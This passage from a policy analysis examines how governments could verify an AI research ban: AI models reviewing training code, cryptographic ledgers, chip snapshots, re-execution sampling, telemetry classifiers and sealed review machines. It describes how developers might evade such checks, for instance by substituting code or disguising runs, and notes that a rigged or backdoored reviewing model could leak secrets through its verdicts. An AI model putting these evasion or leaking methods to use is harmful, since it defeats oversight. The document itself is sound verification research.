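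A second reviewing model would help only to the extent that its mistakes differed from the first model's. If the two models made errors independently and the authority acted only when both flagged a change, the 200 false flags would drop to about four, and the detection rate would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. But Kim and colleagues found that different AI reviewers of the same paper raised similar points 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. These figures cover valid criticisms as well as mistaken ones, so they are only indirect evidence of how often two models share a mistake. Still, they suggest that a second model would help less than this calculation implies, and that a person should check some of the changes on which both models agree.

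### A test that would settle the question

AI companies already have most of the material for a proper test of whether AI models can recognise prohibited research in code. Their old repositories contain thousands of ordinary changes and a few ideas that turned out to be important, and the companies now know which were which. The test would need to use ideas that the companies never published, and the models reviewing the code would need to have been trained before anyone could have described those ideas. Otherwise a model might recognise a famous method from its training data, and the result would look like evidence that it can identify new ideas.

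Each reviewing model would receive the code and logs as they stood on a certain date, with the list of methods approved at that date. It would report what each change did, whether the method was new and whether it was likely to matter, and the testers would score the three answers separately. The collection should include many hard cases, such as a change of settings or a safety method that also raised capability. Experts would classify the same changes without seeing the models' answers or one another's. The testers should also repeat the review with differently worded instructions, given how much wording affected the judges in Sternlicht and colleagues' experiment.

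Ordinary changes would have to make up nearly all of the collection. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 independent permitted changes without a single false alarm. Because mistakes cluster, those changes should come from as many projects as possible. With 300 important ideas, the testers could measure a 90 per cent detection rate to within about three and a half percentage points. One company might not have that many. Several would then have to contribute, and they would want the test to be run where competitors could not see their code.

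The governments should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results. A model that found 90 per cent of the important ideas and flagged fewer than one ordinary change in a thousand would be good enough to set the order in which inspectors read the code. One with a false-alarm rate of several per cent might still help auditors choose whom to interview. If the experts could not agree on which changes broke the rules, the authority would have to write clearer rules before it tested another model.

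## Whether the code shown is the code that ran

Suppose the translation company replaces its unlisted optimiser with the old one in the code it submits, and gets approval. It could then train with the unlisted optimiser anyway. It could also train as declared and test the unlisted optimiser in a separate, undeclared run. Inspectors who understood every submitted line would still miss both violations, because the company never submitted the code that broke the rules.

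To catch a developer swapping in different code, inspectors need evidence that links the approved code to the model the run produced. They can catch undeclared runs only if they know what every chip was doing.

### The Huawei centre

Britain has spent years trying to match reviewed code to finished software. The Chinese company Huawei was a major supplier of equipment for British broadband and mobile networks, and since 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) has examined its products for security risks. Huawei's British subsidiary owns the centre, but an oversight board reports on the centre's work to the government's National Security Adviser (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (Gilmore, 2020) described a team of 50 people with full access to Huawei's source code.

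Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Reviewing the source is of little use unless somebody can confirm that the binary came from it. The obvious test is to compile the reviewed source and compare the result with the binary in the equipment.

In 2018 the National Cyber Security Centre found that four Huawei products lacked this "binary equivalence", and Huawei was not due to finish fixing its development process until mid-2020, according to Silicon Republic. ITPro's *UK gov* reported that the oversight board could offer only "limited assurance" that the products were safe. A year later the board called Huawei's build process unmanageable, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019). Converge Digest's *UK raises software engineering concerns in security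 evaluation of Huawei* reported that the board had seen "no material progress" on the previous year's problems.

Skadden (2019) wrote that the board did not think the Chinese state was responsible for the defects. Poor engineering was enough to defeat a well-staffed review, even though the company badly wanted to keep its British customers. Under a research ban, inspectors who found a mismatch would therefore have a reason to investigate but no proof of cheating. They would also have a harder job than the staff at Banbury, who examined finished products rather than research code.

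### Reproducible builds

Engineers can prevent such mismatches by making their builds reproducible. SRLabs (2025), a security firm that audited the Reproducible Builds project, describes the aim as getting the same output every time from the same source code and build environment. Ordinary builds often don't achieve this, for trivial reasons. For example, a compiler may write the current time into the binary, so two builds a minute apart differ.

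Open-source projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have removed many of these differences. Large companies find it harder. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* attributes this to strict security requirements, complicated dependencies on other people's software and the large volume of code changes, all of which AI companies also have.

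If an AI company managed to make its builds reproducible, inspectors could build the approved training program themselves and compare it with the program on the cluster. They would have to include the configuration file. They would also have to fix the version of every library, because much training code is written in Python and calls a lot of other software as it runs.

The approved program could be on the disk while the chips run a different one. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, can prove which program it loaded, but only to inspectors who trust the chip's manufacturer.

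### A signed history of the code

A company can at least make any later change to its records detectable. It would use a commitment, a fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file, typically 256 bits long whatever the file's size. Changing one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A company could hand over the fingerprint in March and the file in June, and inspectors could confirm that the file had not changed since March. They would learn nothing about its content in the meantime, provided the company had mixed in a random number to stop them from testing guesses.

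*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how North Korea could use commitments in disarmament talks. The United States wants a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea fears that it would serve as a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 points and use a fingerprint to commit to what was at each one, even if nothing was there. A program would combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remained, which is the only one North Korea would publish.

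North Korea could later reveal a single site and prove that it had been on the original list, without revealing any others. If the United States suspected another location, it could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry. North Korea could also sign a new declaration at regular intervals and include the fingerprint of the previous one, creating a ledger that it could not rewrite or disown.

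The same structure would work for code. A company with a million files could prove that one of them belonged to a committed version by supplying about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Version-control systems such as Git already link each version to the one before it by fingerprint. But the company controls its own repository and can rebuild the whole history with false dates. The verification authority could detect this if it held a signed fingerprint for every day.

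The translation company, for example, could show that its optimiser predated the agreement if it had given someone else a fingerprint of the code beforehand.

However, a ledger does not show that any chip ran the code recorded in it, or that all of the company's code is there. Philippe and colleagues could deal with omissions because a map has a fixed number of places. A repository has no such fixed number, but a cluster has a fixed number of chips, so the company could make one entry for each chip and hour, naming the run and the version of the code. For 256 chips over thirty days, that would be 184,320 entries, not many more than on the North Korean map. Inspectors could ask to see the entry for any chip and hour, but they would still need independent evidence of what the chip had been doing.

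### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed getting that evidence from the chips themselves. Much of the later work on verifying training builds on this scheme, which has five steps:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners.
2. At random moments, firmware (the chip's built-in software) pauses each chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware stores its fingerprint. If the owner knew when this would happen, it could swap in a harmless model beforehand.
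3. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints from along the way. Inspectors receive the transcript's fingerprints.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For each one, the developer must point to a transcript that accounts for that piece of the model.
5. On a cluster that both sides trust, inspectors carry out re-execution, which means running parts of the training again. They start from one checkpoint, use the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next.

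The inspectors can then check the transcript for banned methods. If the developer cannot produce a transcript that leads to the stored fingerprint, that counts against the developer.

Shavit also gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect, assuming that the firmware copies each chip's memory once every ten days on average. For a stock of 100,000 H100s, that number depends heavily on the size of the run. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft agreement's cap, within thirty days of its end, inspectors would need to inspect about 7,600 chips a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000, so eight could do this. For a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the level at which the draft requires approval, they would need about 764,000 inspections a year, or more than seven for every chip.

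Some of the scheme's technical problems are still unsolved. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and the firmware has to work out which part of the memory holds the model. The hardest problem is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the right fingerprint. Shavit adapted an earlier technique called proof of learning, which lets a developer show that it trained a model, but other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. Committing to the settings and data before training would make forgery harder, because the developer cannot yet know what the chips will record.

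### How many segments to run again

Re-executing a whole run would cost as much computing as the run itself, so inspectors would have to choose segments. Suppose a run has *N* segments between checkpoints, *k* of them differ from the declaration, and inspectors re-execute *s* at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the altered segments is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a run of 1,000 segments, this gives:

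| Altered segments | 10 re-executed | 100 re-executed | 300 re-executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a company used an unlisted optimiser throughout a run, every segment would be altered, so re-executing any one of them would be enough to catch it. A short experiment inside a long permitted run is much harder to find. In a run of 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, ten segments out of 1,000 come to almost 10²¹ FLOP, enough for a good deal of small-scale research.

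Re-executing 100 segments adds 10 per cent to the computation the run requires, and re-executing 300 adds 30 per cent. Shavit thinks that developers would accept an extra 1 per cent much more easily than an extra 20. But with only 1 per cent, inspectors would find at least one of the ten altered segments only about one time in ten.

The formula assumes that the company commits to its transcript before it learns which segments the inspectors have chosen, and that inspectors always recognise an altered segment when they re-run it. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one of ten altered segments with 300 re-executions would fall from 97 to about 80 per cent.

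Baker and colleagues also point out that if a false transcript joins the records of two different runs, the only discrepancy may be at the join, and a random sample will probably miss it. Inspectors would need a test that is practical to apply to every segment.

### Why honest runs differ

Inspectors cannot simply require the re-executed checkpoint to match the original exactly, because chips round their results and can add numbers in a different order on each run. With three digits of precision, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. These small differences grow over many training steps. Using a different model of chip adds more variation.

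The usual answer is to set a tolerance. Inspectors measure the distance between their checkpoint and the company's, then divide it by the average distance that the two runs moved from the starting point. If both runs moved 10 units and finished 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If the company had declared a learning rate of 0.0003 but used 0.0002, its parameters would have moved roughly two-thirds as far, and the error would be about 0.4 if the direction was the same. A tolerance between 0.02 and 0.4 would separate the two cases. A tighter tolerance would catch more real changes, but inspectors would also accuse honest companies more often.

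Baker and colleagues report that hardware noise was small compared with the effect of undeclared changes in some training experiments. But those experiments used modest models, and a subtle change of method might move the parameters much less than a different learning rate would.

The governments would also have to agree on what to do about a mismatch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an undated working draft, points out that a failed check could result from cheating, a mistake in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Violators who can always blame a malfunction won't be deterred, but treating every fault as a violation will lead to false accusations that destroy the agreement. The draft proposes agreeing in advance on a procedure in which the company discloses more and more until both sides can tell what caused the failure.

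### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment. The procedure first limits the company's freedom to invent a transcript. Training normally starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and a number called a seed determines both. The company must compute this seed from the fingerprints of all its training data and a random number of its choice. If it later swaps even one document, the seed changes, and the declared order no longer fits the checkpoints.

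The next test relies on memory. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

If the average error is 3.0 and the error on the passage is 2.9, the score is 0.1. Inspectors check that the score for each segment's data peaks at the checkpoint that follows that segment. They need to test only 1 per cent of the data, and the new tests use 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-execution.

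The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The researchers also examined public models of up to 1 billion parameters. The memory test detected fake checkpoints that they had made by averaging real ones. It could not detect extra data that a company had not declared, because inspectors would not know which passages to test. But when the researchers secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the parameters moved unusually far, and re-executing that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

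Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests catch every attack. The tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, and a company might be able to hide larger changes by briefly using settings other than those it reported. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would have to worry about the settings at least as much as the data.

The procedure also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates training data during training, because the company cannot compute a seed from data that does not exist yet. Companies such as OpenAI now train models this way on a large scale, so the tests would not cover some of the most important runs.

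### Checking that the code really trains

Baker and colleagues turned these ideas into a more general method in 2025. Inspectors would confirm that the declared program produces the declared result, then add enough constraints that the company could not realistically have produced the same declaration any other way. Besides random seeds and memory tests, Baker and colleagues suggest checking intermediate results and whether the model improves at the rate expected from its size and data. Nobody knows yet which combination of constraints would be sufficient.

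They also consider a threat that Choi and colleagues do not address explicitly, which is that the declared code might only look like training code. Their remedy is to make the company divide it into separate parts. One part computes the model's error on a batch of data, another computes the gradient (how the error would change if each parameter changed), and a third updates the parameters:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

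Here *W*ᵢ stands for the parameters at step *i*, *g*ᵢ for the gradient and *u* for the update rule. Inspectors run each part on its own and check the gradient with a program they already trust. They can also require the update rule to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters.

This would also make a research ban easier to enforce, because a new optimiser would have to appear in *u*, where a reviewing model could compare it with the approved ones. A company might have to submit a second, faster version of its code for the real run, and inspectors would compare the outputs of the two versions. A training method that did not use gradients would not fit the template, so the authority would have to refuse it or examine it separately.

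Later proposals rely less on the chips. In the *System overview*, inspectors attach network taps to a data centre's cables. The taps record the traffic and send inspectors only signed fingerprints of it, while the company keeps the traffic itself. Inspectors later choose random samples for checking in a sealed environment. The draft recommends this over Shavit's firmware because it would work with existing chips, and rival governments would not have to trust each other's chip manufacturers.

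The amount of traffic is a problem, since one tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has worked out how to prove from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### Runs that nobody declared

A correct transcript for one run does not rule out other runs. Inspectors could look for unexplained chip time, like the nineteen extra days in the invented experiment log. A gap that large is easy to notice, but a smaller one is not, because programs can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's rated speed.

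Suppose the company reports that its 256 H100s ran for eleven days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. If the chips actually reached 50 per cent, they finished the declared run in 8.8 days. In the remaining 2.2 days they could have performed another 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the amount that requires approval.

Inspectors could also try to tell from a chip's behaviour whether it was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings do not directly show the code or data. The researchers used readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip to train a classifier to separate training from everything else. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as other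 work. The rest were inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and unrelated tasks such as video processing.

One reason to expect this to work is that training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because it also computes gradients, which takes about twice as many operations as computing the model's output. A company can spread the extra energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

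The researchers alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds, which produced 20 families of disguise. To simulate a violator using a new kind of disguise, they removed one family at a time from the training examples and tested the classifier on that family.

| Test | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% |
| An unfamiliar kind of disguise, without inside knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
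| An unfamiliar disguise spread over several chips | at least 99.6% |
| An unfamiliar disguise designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

These are strong results, but the runs lasted less than three minutes on average and used at most eight chips. A real training run would give the classifier far more time, but a real data centre would have a messier mix of work. The false-alarm rate was 3.06 per cent, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of every 10,000 chips doing no training. Inspectors could lower that figure by accepting more missed training runs.

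The method depends on readings that the company has not falsified. A company that owns the hardware also controls the software that reports the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari say that governments would need tamper-resistant chips and a secure channel to the inspectors. Other researchers are trying to measure from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses sensors to measure the current flowing into an H200 chip, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power use. An operator may be able to smooth out that rhythm before it reaches the meter.

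### Training is not the same as banned research

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not be enough to enforce a research ban, because it would label the translation company's run "training" with either optimiser. It would also give that label to both a hospital adjusting a small model and a team testing a banned method, and the two might use the same chips for the same number of hours.

Some banned research might not look like training. A team could spend most of its computing power on inference, either to generate artificial training data or to test finished models. In reinforcement learning, a model may spend much of its time producing answers between updates to its parameters.

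Telemetry is more useful for finding gaps in a company's declarations. If a cluster is supposed to be serving customers but the readings suggest training, inspectors can ask for the transcript. If the company has recorded every chip-hour in a ledger, they can also ask for the exact version of the code and have a model review it. These checks don't cover chips outside monitored clusters.

### What exists and what would settle the matter

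| Method | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | In use for ordinary software, difficult in large commercial systems |
| Matching reviewed code to shipped software | Tried at the Huawei centre, with poor results in 2018 and 2019 |
| Signed fingerprints of code | Standard technology, but only proposed as a treaty record |
| Training-data checks | Tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
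| Telemetry | Tested on up to eight chips at a time, without tamper-proof readings |
| Network taps with re-execution | Pilot under construction |
| Random snapshots by chip firmware | Proposed |

Treaty ledgers are at an early stage in nuclear arms control too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, built on commitments. UNIDIR (2025), a United Nations research institute, suggests that a state could use cryptographic declarations to show that some of its missile silos are empty.

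Companies have begun to build hardware tests of AI verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building on a rack of H200s, using network taps and recomputing the chips' work. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (people who try to defeat the system) controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and include no results.

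A convincing demonstration would run for a month on a working cluster of perhaps a thousand chips, with its usual mix of training, experiments and customer traffic. A red team would secretly substitute code in some declared runs and leave other runs undeclared. Some of the undeclared runs should be small tests of an unlisted optimiser, since these are the most important runs to catch under a research ban. Some of the declared runs should use reinforcement learning. The inspectors would see only what an agreement would allow them to see.

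Testers who caught all of 29 independent violations could be 95 per cent confident that their detection rate was above 90 per cent. To show with the same confidence that they wrongly accused fewer than one honest run in a hundred, they would need 299 honest runs without a false accusation. They should report their results for substituted code and undeclared experiments separately, because good results on large declared runs could otherwise hide a failure to find small undeclared experiments. They should also publish the cost of the extra computing. The *System overview* aims for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

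## Whether code can be inspected without exposing secrets

A verification system that caught every violation would still fail if developers and their governments refused to let it near their code. They have good reason to be cautious, because a training method can be very small. AdamW, the optimiser in the invented configuration file, is a published example. Developers often make a model's parameters shrink slightly at every step, which helps the model to handle new data. Users of an older optimiser, Adam, mixed this shrinkage into the gradient. AdamW applies it directly to the parameters:

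*W* ← *W* − η(*a* + λ*W*)

Here *W* stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, *a* for Adam's usual adjustment and λ for the amount of shrinkage. The improvement is the placement of the term λ*W*. An engineer who had seen an unpublished line like this could write it down from memory a year later, and a rival company could try it the same day.

Experiment logs can be even more valuable to a rival because they also show which ideas failed. If only two of the forty ideas in a log worked, a reader can go straight to those two and skip 95 per cent of the experiments.

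### Who a leak would hurt

Companies mainly fear losing secrets to competitors, who usually obey contracts and courts but could hire former inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits its staff to seven years. If an AI authority had the same rule, people who knew several companies' methods would regularly leave it. If it barred them from AI jobs for two years, each might forgo a million dollars or more in pay.

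Governments fear foreign intelligence services, which no court can punish. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that monitoring a computing cluster could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which facilities do national security work. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used an earlier inspection regime, the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military sites to limit what inspectors can see.

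Under a research ban, inspection could also spread the methods it is supposed to contain, which would matter even if the company that invented a method were happy to share it. Scher cites the "born secret" doctrine in American law, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the start. An authority could treat every flagged method the same way, but a government that heard a company had failed its review because of a new optimiser would still learn that a better optimiser may exist and who has it. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state looking for such information.

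Confidentiality rules help only if the authority can keep what it learns to itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that AI developers might cooperate more readily with a body that kept their declarations confidential. Under the draft agreement, however, the United States and China would each assess compliance independently, and Scher and colleagues would not let the authority filter or withhold information from the US government. If the Chinese government had the same right to information, it could receive anything the authority held about an American company, so the authority could protect a company's code only by never holding it.

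### Reading rooms

American courts face a similar problem in patent lawsuits between technology companies. The federal court in northern California has a model order for such cases. The suing company's experts read the source code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no network connection. They may not copy files, though they can ask for limited portions on paper, and the code's owner may watch to make sure they follow these rules. Anyone who reads the most sensitive material may not work on related patent applications until two years after the case ends. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement for authors who were suing it and wanted to inspect its training data.

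Some suppliers also show code to governments in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues cite Microsoft and Huawei as examples. The Russian security company Kaspersky opened a centre of this kind in Zurich in 2018, but the United States still banned sales of its software in 2024.

A reading room can provide a lot of assurance, because an expert can trace a suspicious function through the rest of the code. Guards can stop the expert from leaving with a copy of the code, but they can't stop the expert from remembering a secret that fits in one line.

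Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version for disputes that automated checks cannot resolve. A human assessor would read the material in a neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement, compliant or not. The signal might be as simple as a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards the assessor might be barred from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

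### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, but it can limit what inspectors see by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings to visit instead of visiting them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

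Scher notes that no state has ever used this right, so managed access remains untested in the hardest case. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back from using it when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and they propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adapts the idea to software in military systems such as drones. The owner would open some parts to inspectors (verification zones) and keep others closed (quarantine zones). To prove that a human controls a drone's weapons, the owner would open the weapons software and let inspectors trace where its commands come from. The inspectors would assume that AI might control anything that takes orders from a quarantine zone.

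A developer could open its optimiser and loss function to inspectors but keep its data pipeline closed. This works best if the code has clear boundaries, like the separate update rule that Baker and colleagues would require. But under a research ban, inspectors would have to assume that the closed part contains the banned method. They could refuse to approve the run or demand to see more.

Letting inspectors choose which files to open also has a drawback, because they may miss a banned method. Suppose a repository has 1,000 files and inspectors may open 50, which they pick at random. If a banned method occupies one file, they have a 5 per cent chance of opening it. If it affects 20 files, they have about a 65 per cent chance of opening at least one.

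### Instruments that report only a result

Chemical weapons inspectors can run their analysis equipment in a blinded mode. The equipment then compares the substances in a sample with a library of relevant chemicals but displays only the matches, so a factory can show that a tank contains no listed nerve agent without revealing the recipe for its product.

Nuclear inspectors have used instruments in a similar way, distinguishing missile types by their neutron emissions under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Because a detailed measurement of a warhead would reveal too much about its design, researchers have built devices called information barriers, which take the measurement, compare it with an agreed standard and show only a red or green light.

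Inspectors using such a device need to know that the green light is genuine, and the host needs to know that the device is not recording the details. Researchers at Princeton University built one around a processor from the 1970s, because nobody designing a chip then could have planned to sabotage a future treaty. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, three decades of work have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. A machine that can run a reviewing model is far more complicated than those chips.

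Training code also lacks an equivalent of the neutron count. These instruments work because experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that AI has no comparable method. Even an objective standard can miss violations if it is incomplete. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, so a test restricted to listed chemicals would have missed them before then. A test that flags any training method not on an approved list would avoid that failure but cause more false alarms.

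### A reviewing model in a sealed machine

Harack and colleagues propose that software review the code inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and can guard. A chip with a trusted execution environment would prove which reviewing program it had loaded. The company's code would be readable only inside that environment, and the authority could keep its test questions hidden from the company. Both sides would receive the result, and the machine would then delete the code, whereas a human reviewer could remember what they had read.

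The available hardware may not be secure enough. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the protection in its H100-generation chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection. The attack required physical access, which a government hosting the data centre would have. *System overview* also doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

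It therefore proposes keeping the evidence in the developer's building and checking it on at least three isolated computers from different supply chains. The developer would trust one of them, the foreign inspectors another and a third party the last. All three would receive the same material, and no result would leave unless their outputs matched. The developer would see everything that went out and could strip hidden signals from it. The design exists only on paper. It would remove the need to trust any one manufacturer, but it assumes that nobody has secretly compromised all three machines.

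In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed machine. Such a proof shows that a statement about a file is true without revealing anything else about the file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proof systems require too much computation to be practical even for showing that a large model produced a given answer. Proving a large model's verdict on a repository would involve many such answers. The proof would show only that the agreed model gave that verdict, and the verdict could still be wrong.

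| Arrangement | What inspectors learn | Main safeguard | What it costs in assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Everything they read | Supervision, and limits on later jobs | People can read only a little of the code |
| Managed access | The parts left open | The developer closes the rest | A violation may be in the closed part |
| Single-purpose instrument | One fixed result | The device hides its measurements | It can answer only a question defined in advance |
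| Sealed reviewing model | One verdict per submission | The code stays inside guarded machines | Inspectors cannot check a verdict by reading the code |

### How much a thousand verdicts reveal

It is possible to calculate the most that a sealed reviewing model could give away through its verdicts. Suppose it can return only "pass", "fail" or "refer to a person". A thousand submissions can produce 3¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of verdicts, so inspectors can learn at most

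1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits

where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This is about 198 bytes, less than the text of this paragraph. Ordinary results would reveal far less, because most verdicts would be predictable. If 98 per cent of submissions pass, 1.5 per cent go to a person and 0.5 per cent fail, a thousand independent verdicts carry about 158 bits on average.

The limit applies even if a hostile government wrote the reviewing model, but it isn't low enough to protect a very short secret. A 30-character line of code takes 240 bits in the usual encoding, so a rigged model could reveal it in 152 verdicts. Many of those verdicts would have to be false, and a company that saw its routine changes failing at random would soon complain. The company therefore needs the right to see every verdict as well as the limit.

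Even a one-bit answer can be valuable. Learning whether a company trains with 4-bit numbers, for example, could tell a competitor which of two expensive research programmes to pursue. Repeated reviews could reveal more. If inspectors could check the same code against different halves of an approved list of 50 optimisers, they could identify the company's optimiser in six reviews, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 64 possibilities. The authority should therefore fix the list for long periods, ask every company the same questions and refuse to review unchanged code twice without the company's consent.

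The calculation also leaves out the timing of the verdicts. If inspectors can see which of the day's 1,440 minutes each verdict arrives in, the timing could carry another 10.5 bits per submission, more than six times as much as the verdict itself. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Releasing results in fixed daily batches would remove most of the timing information. To hide the number of submissions as well, the company could send a fixed number every day, using dummy files to make up the difference.

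Faults could also leak information. In *System overview*, one of the three computers could deliberately disagree and so block a verdict, which the draft counts as a one-bit leak. The choice of which verdict to block also carries information. Allowing up to ten faults in 1,000 submissions would raise the limit by about 62 bits in total, so capping faults keeps this leak small.

Written explanations would expose much more than verdicts. An explanation of 100 words has about 600 characters, which could carry up to 4,800 bits in the usual encoding, three times as much as all 1,000 verdicts. Even Scher's one-sentence finding about a novel training algorithm reveals to the inspectors what kind of discovery the company has made. It would be safer to have the model choose one reason for each failure from a fixed list. With 16 standard reasons, each submission would have 18 possible results, and 1,000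 submissions would reveal at most 4,170 bits.

### Who supplies the reviewing model

Neither government would want the other to supply the reviewing model. China might suspect that an American model had been trained to ignore violations by American companies, while those companies might suspect that a Chinese model had been trained to search their code for useful methods. Engineers can check ordinary software for such tricks by reading its code, but they cannot read a model's billions of parameters this way. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can, in some cases, hide a backdoor that no practical test would find.

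If each government ran its own model, and each model wrongly flagged 2 per cent of permitted submissions independently of the other, the two models would give different results for about 39 of every 1,000 permitted submissions. Somebody would have to open those files, and the sealed machine was meant to make that unnecessary.

Each government could instead run an identical copy of one model on its own machines. With the same settings and carefully controlled arithmetic, the copies should give identical verdicts, so any difference would point to a fault or tampering. However, the copies would also share any hidden backdoor. The Princeton approach suggests one remedy, which is to choose a publicly available model that predates serious talk of an agreement. Alternatively, the two governments could train a model together from data and code that both had checked. Either model might be worse at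 reviewing code than the best private one.

The companies would also want to know what the model had been instructed to check. If they could read the instructions, they could write code to pass, but otherwise they would have to trust that the questions were fair. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run checks on material the other keeps hidden, and could call in a human assessor if necessary. Limiting the output to three verdicts also caps the harm a bad question could do.

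### Many companies' code in one place

A neutral data centre holding many companies' code would be an attractive target for spies. Suppose ten companies each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in every year. If they keep their own code, the chance that at least one has it stolen is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If one centre with the same 2 per cent risk holds all of it, a break-in is less likely but exposes all ten. The expected loss is 0.2 companies' code a year either way. In practice the centre would attract more determined attackers, and the loss of ten companies' methods at once could do the kind of damage that a research ban was supposed to prevent.

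Harack and colleagues would let each government erase or even destroy the centre's computers in an emergency, and they suggest using several centres. Deleting each submission after review would also limit how much a thief could take. But inspectors may want to re-examine old code with a better model, and deletion would prevent that unless the company kept a copy.

*System overview* proposes keeping the code at each company, with inspectors holding only fingerprints of it for later checks. This seems the better default for code review, since it creates no new collection of secrets. However, inspectors would have to guard equipment at many sites, often in the territory of the government they are checking.

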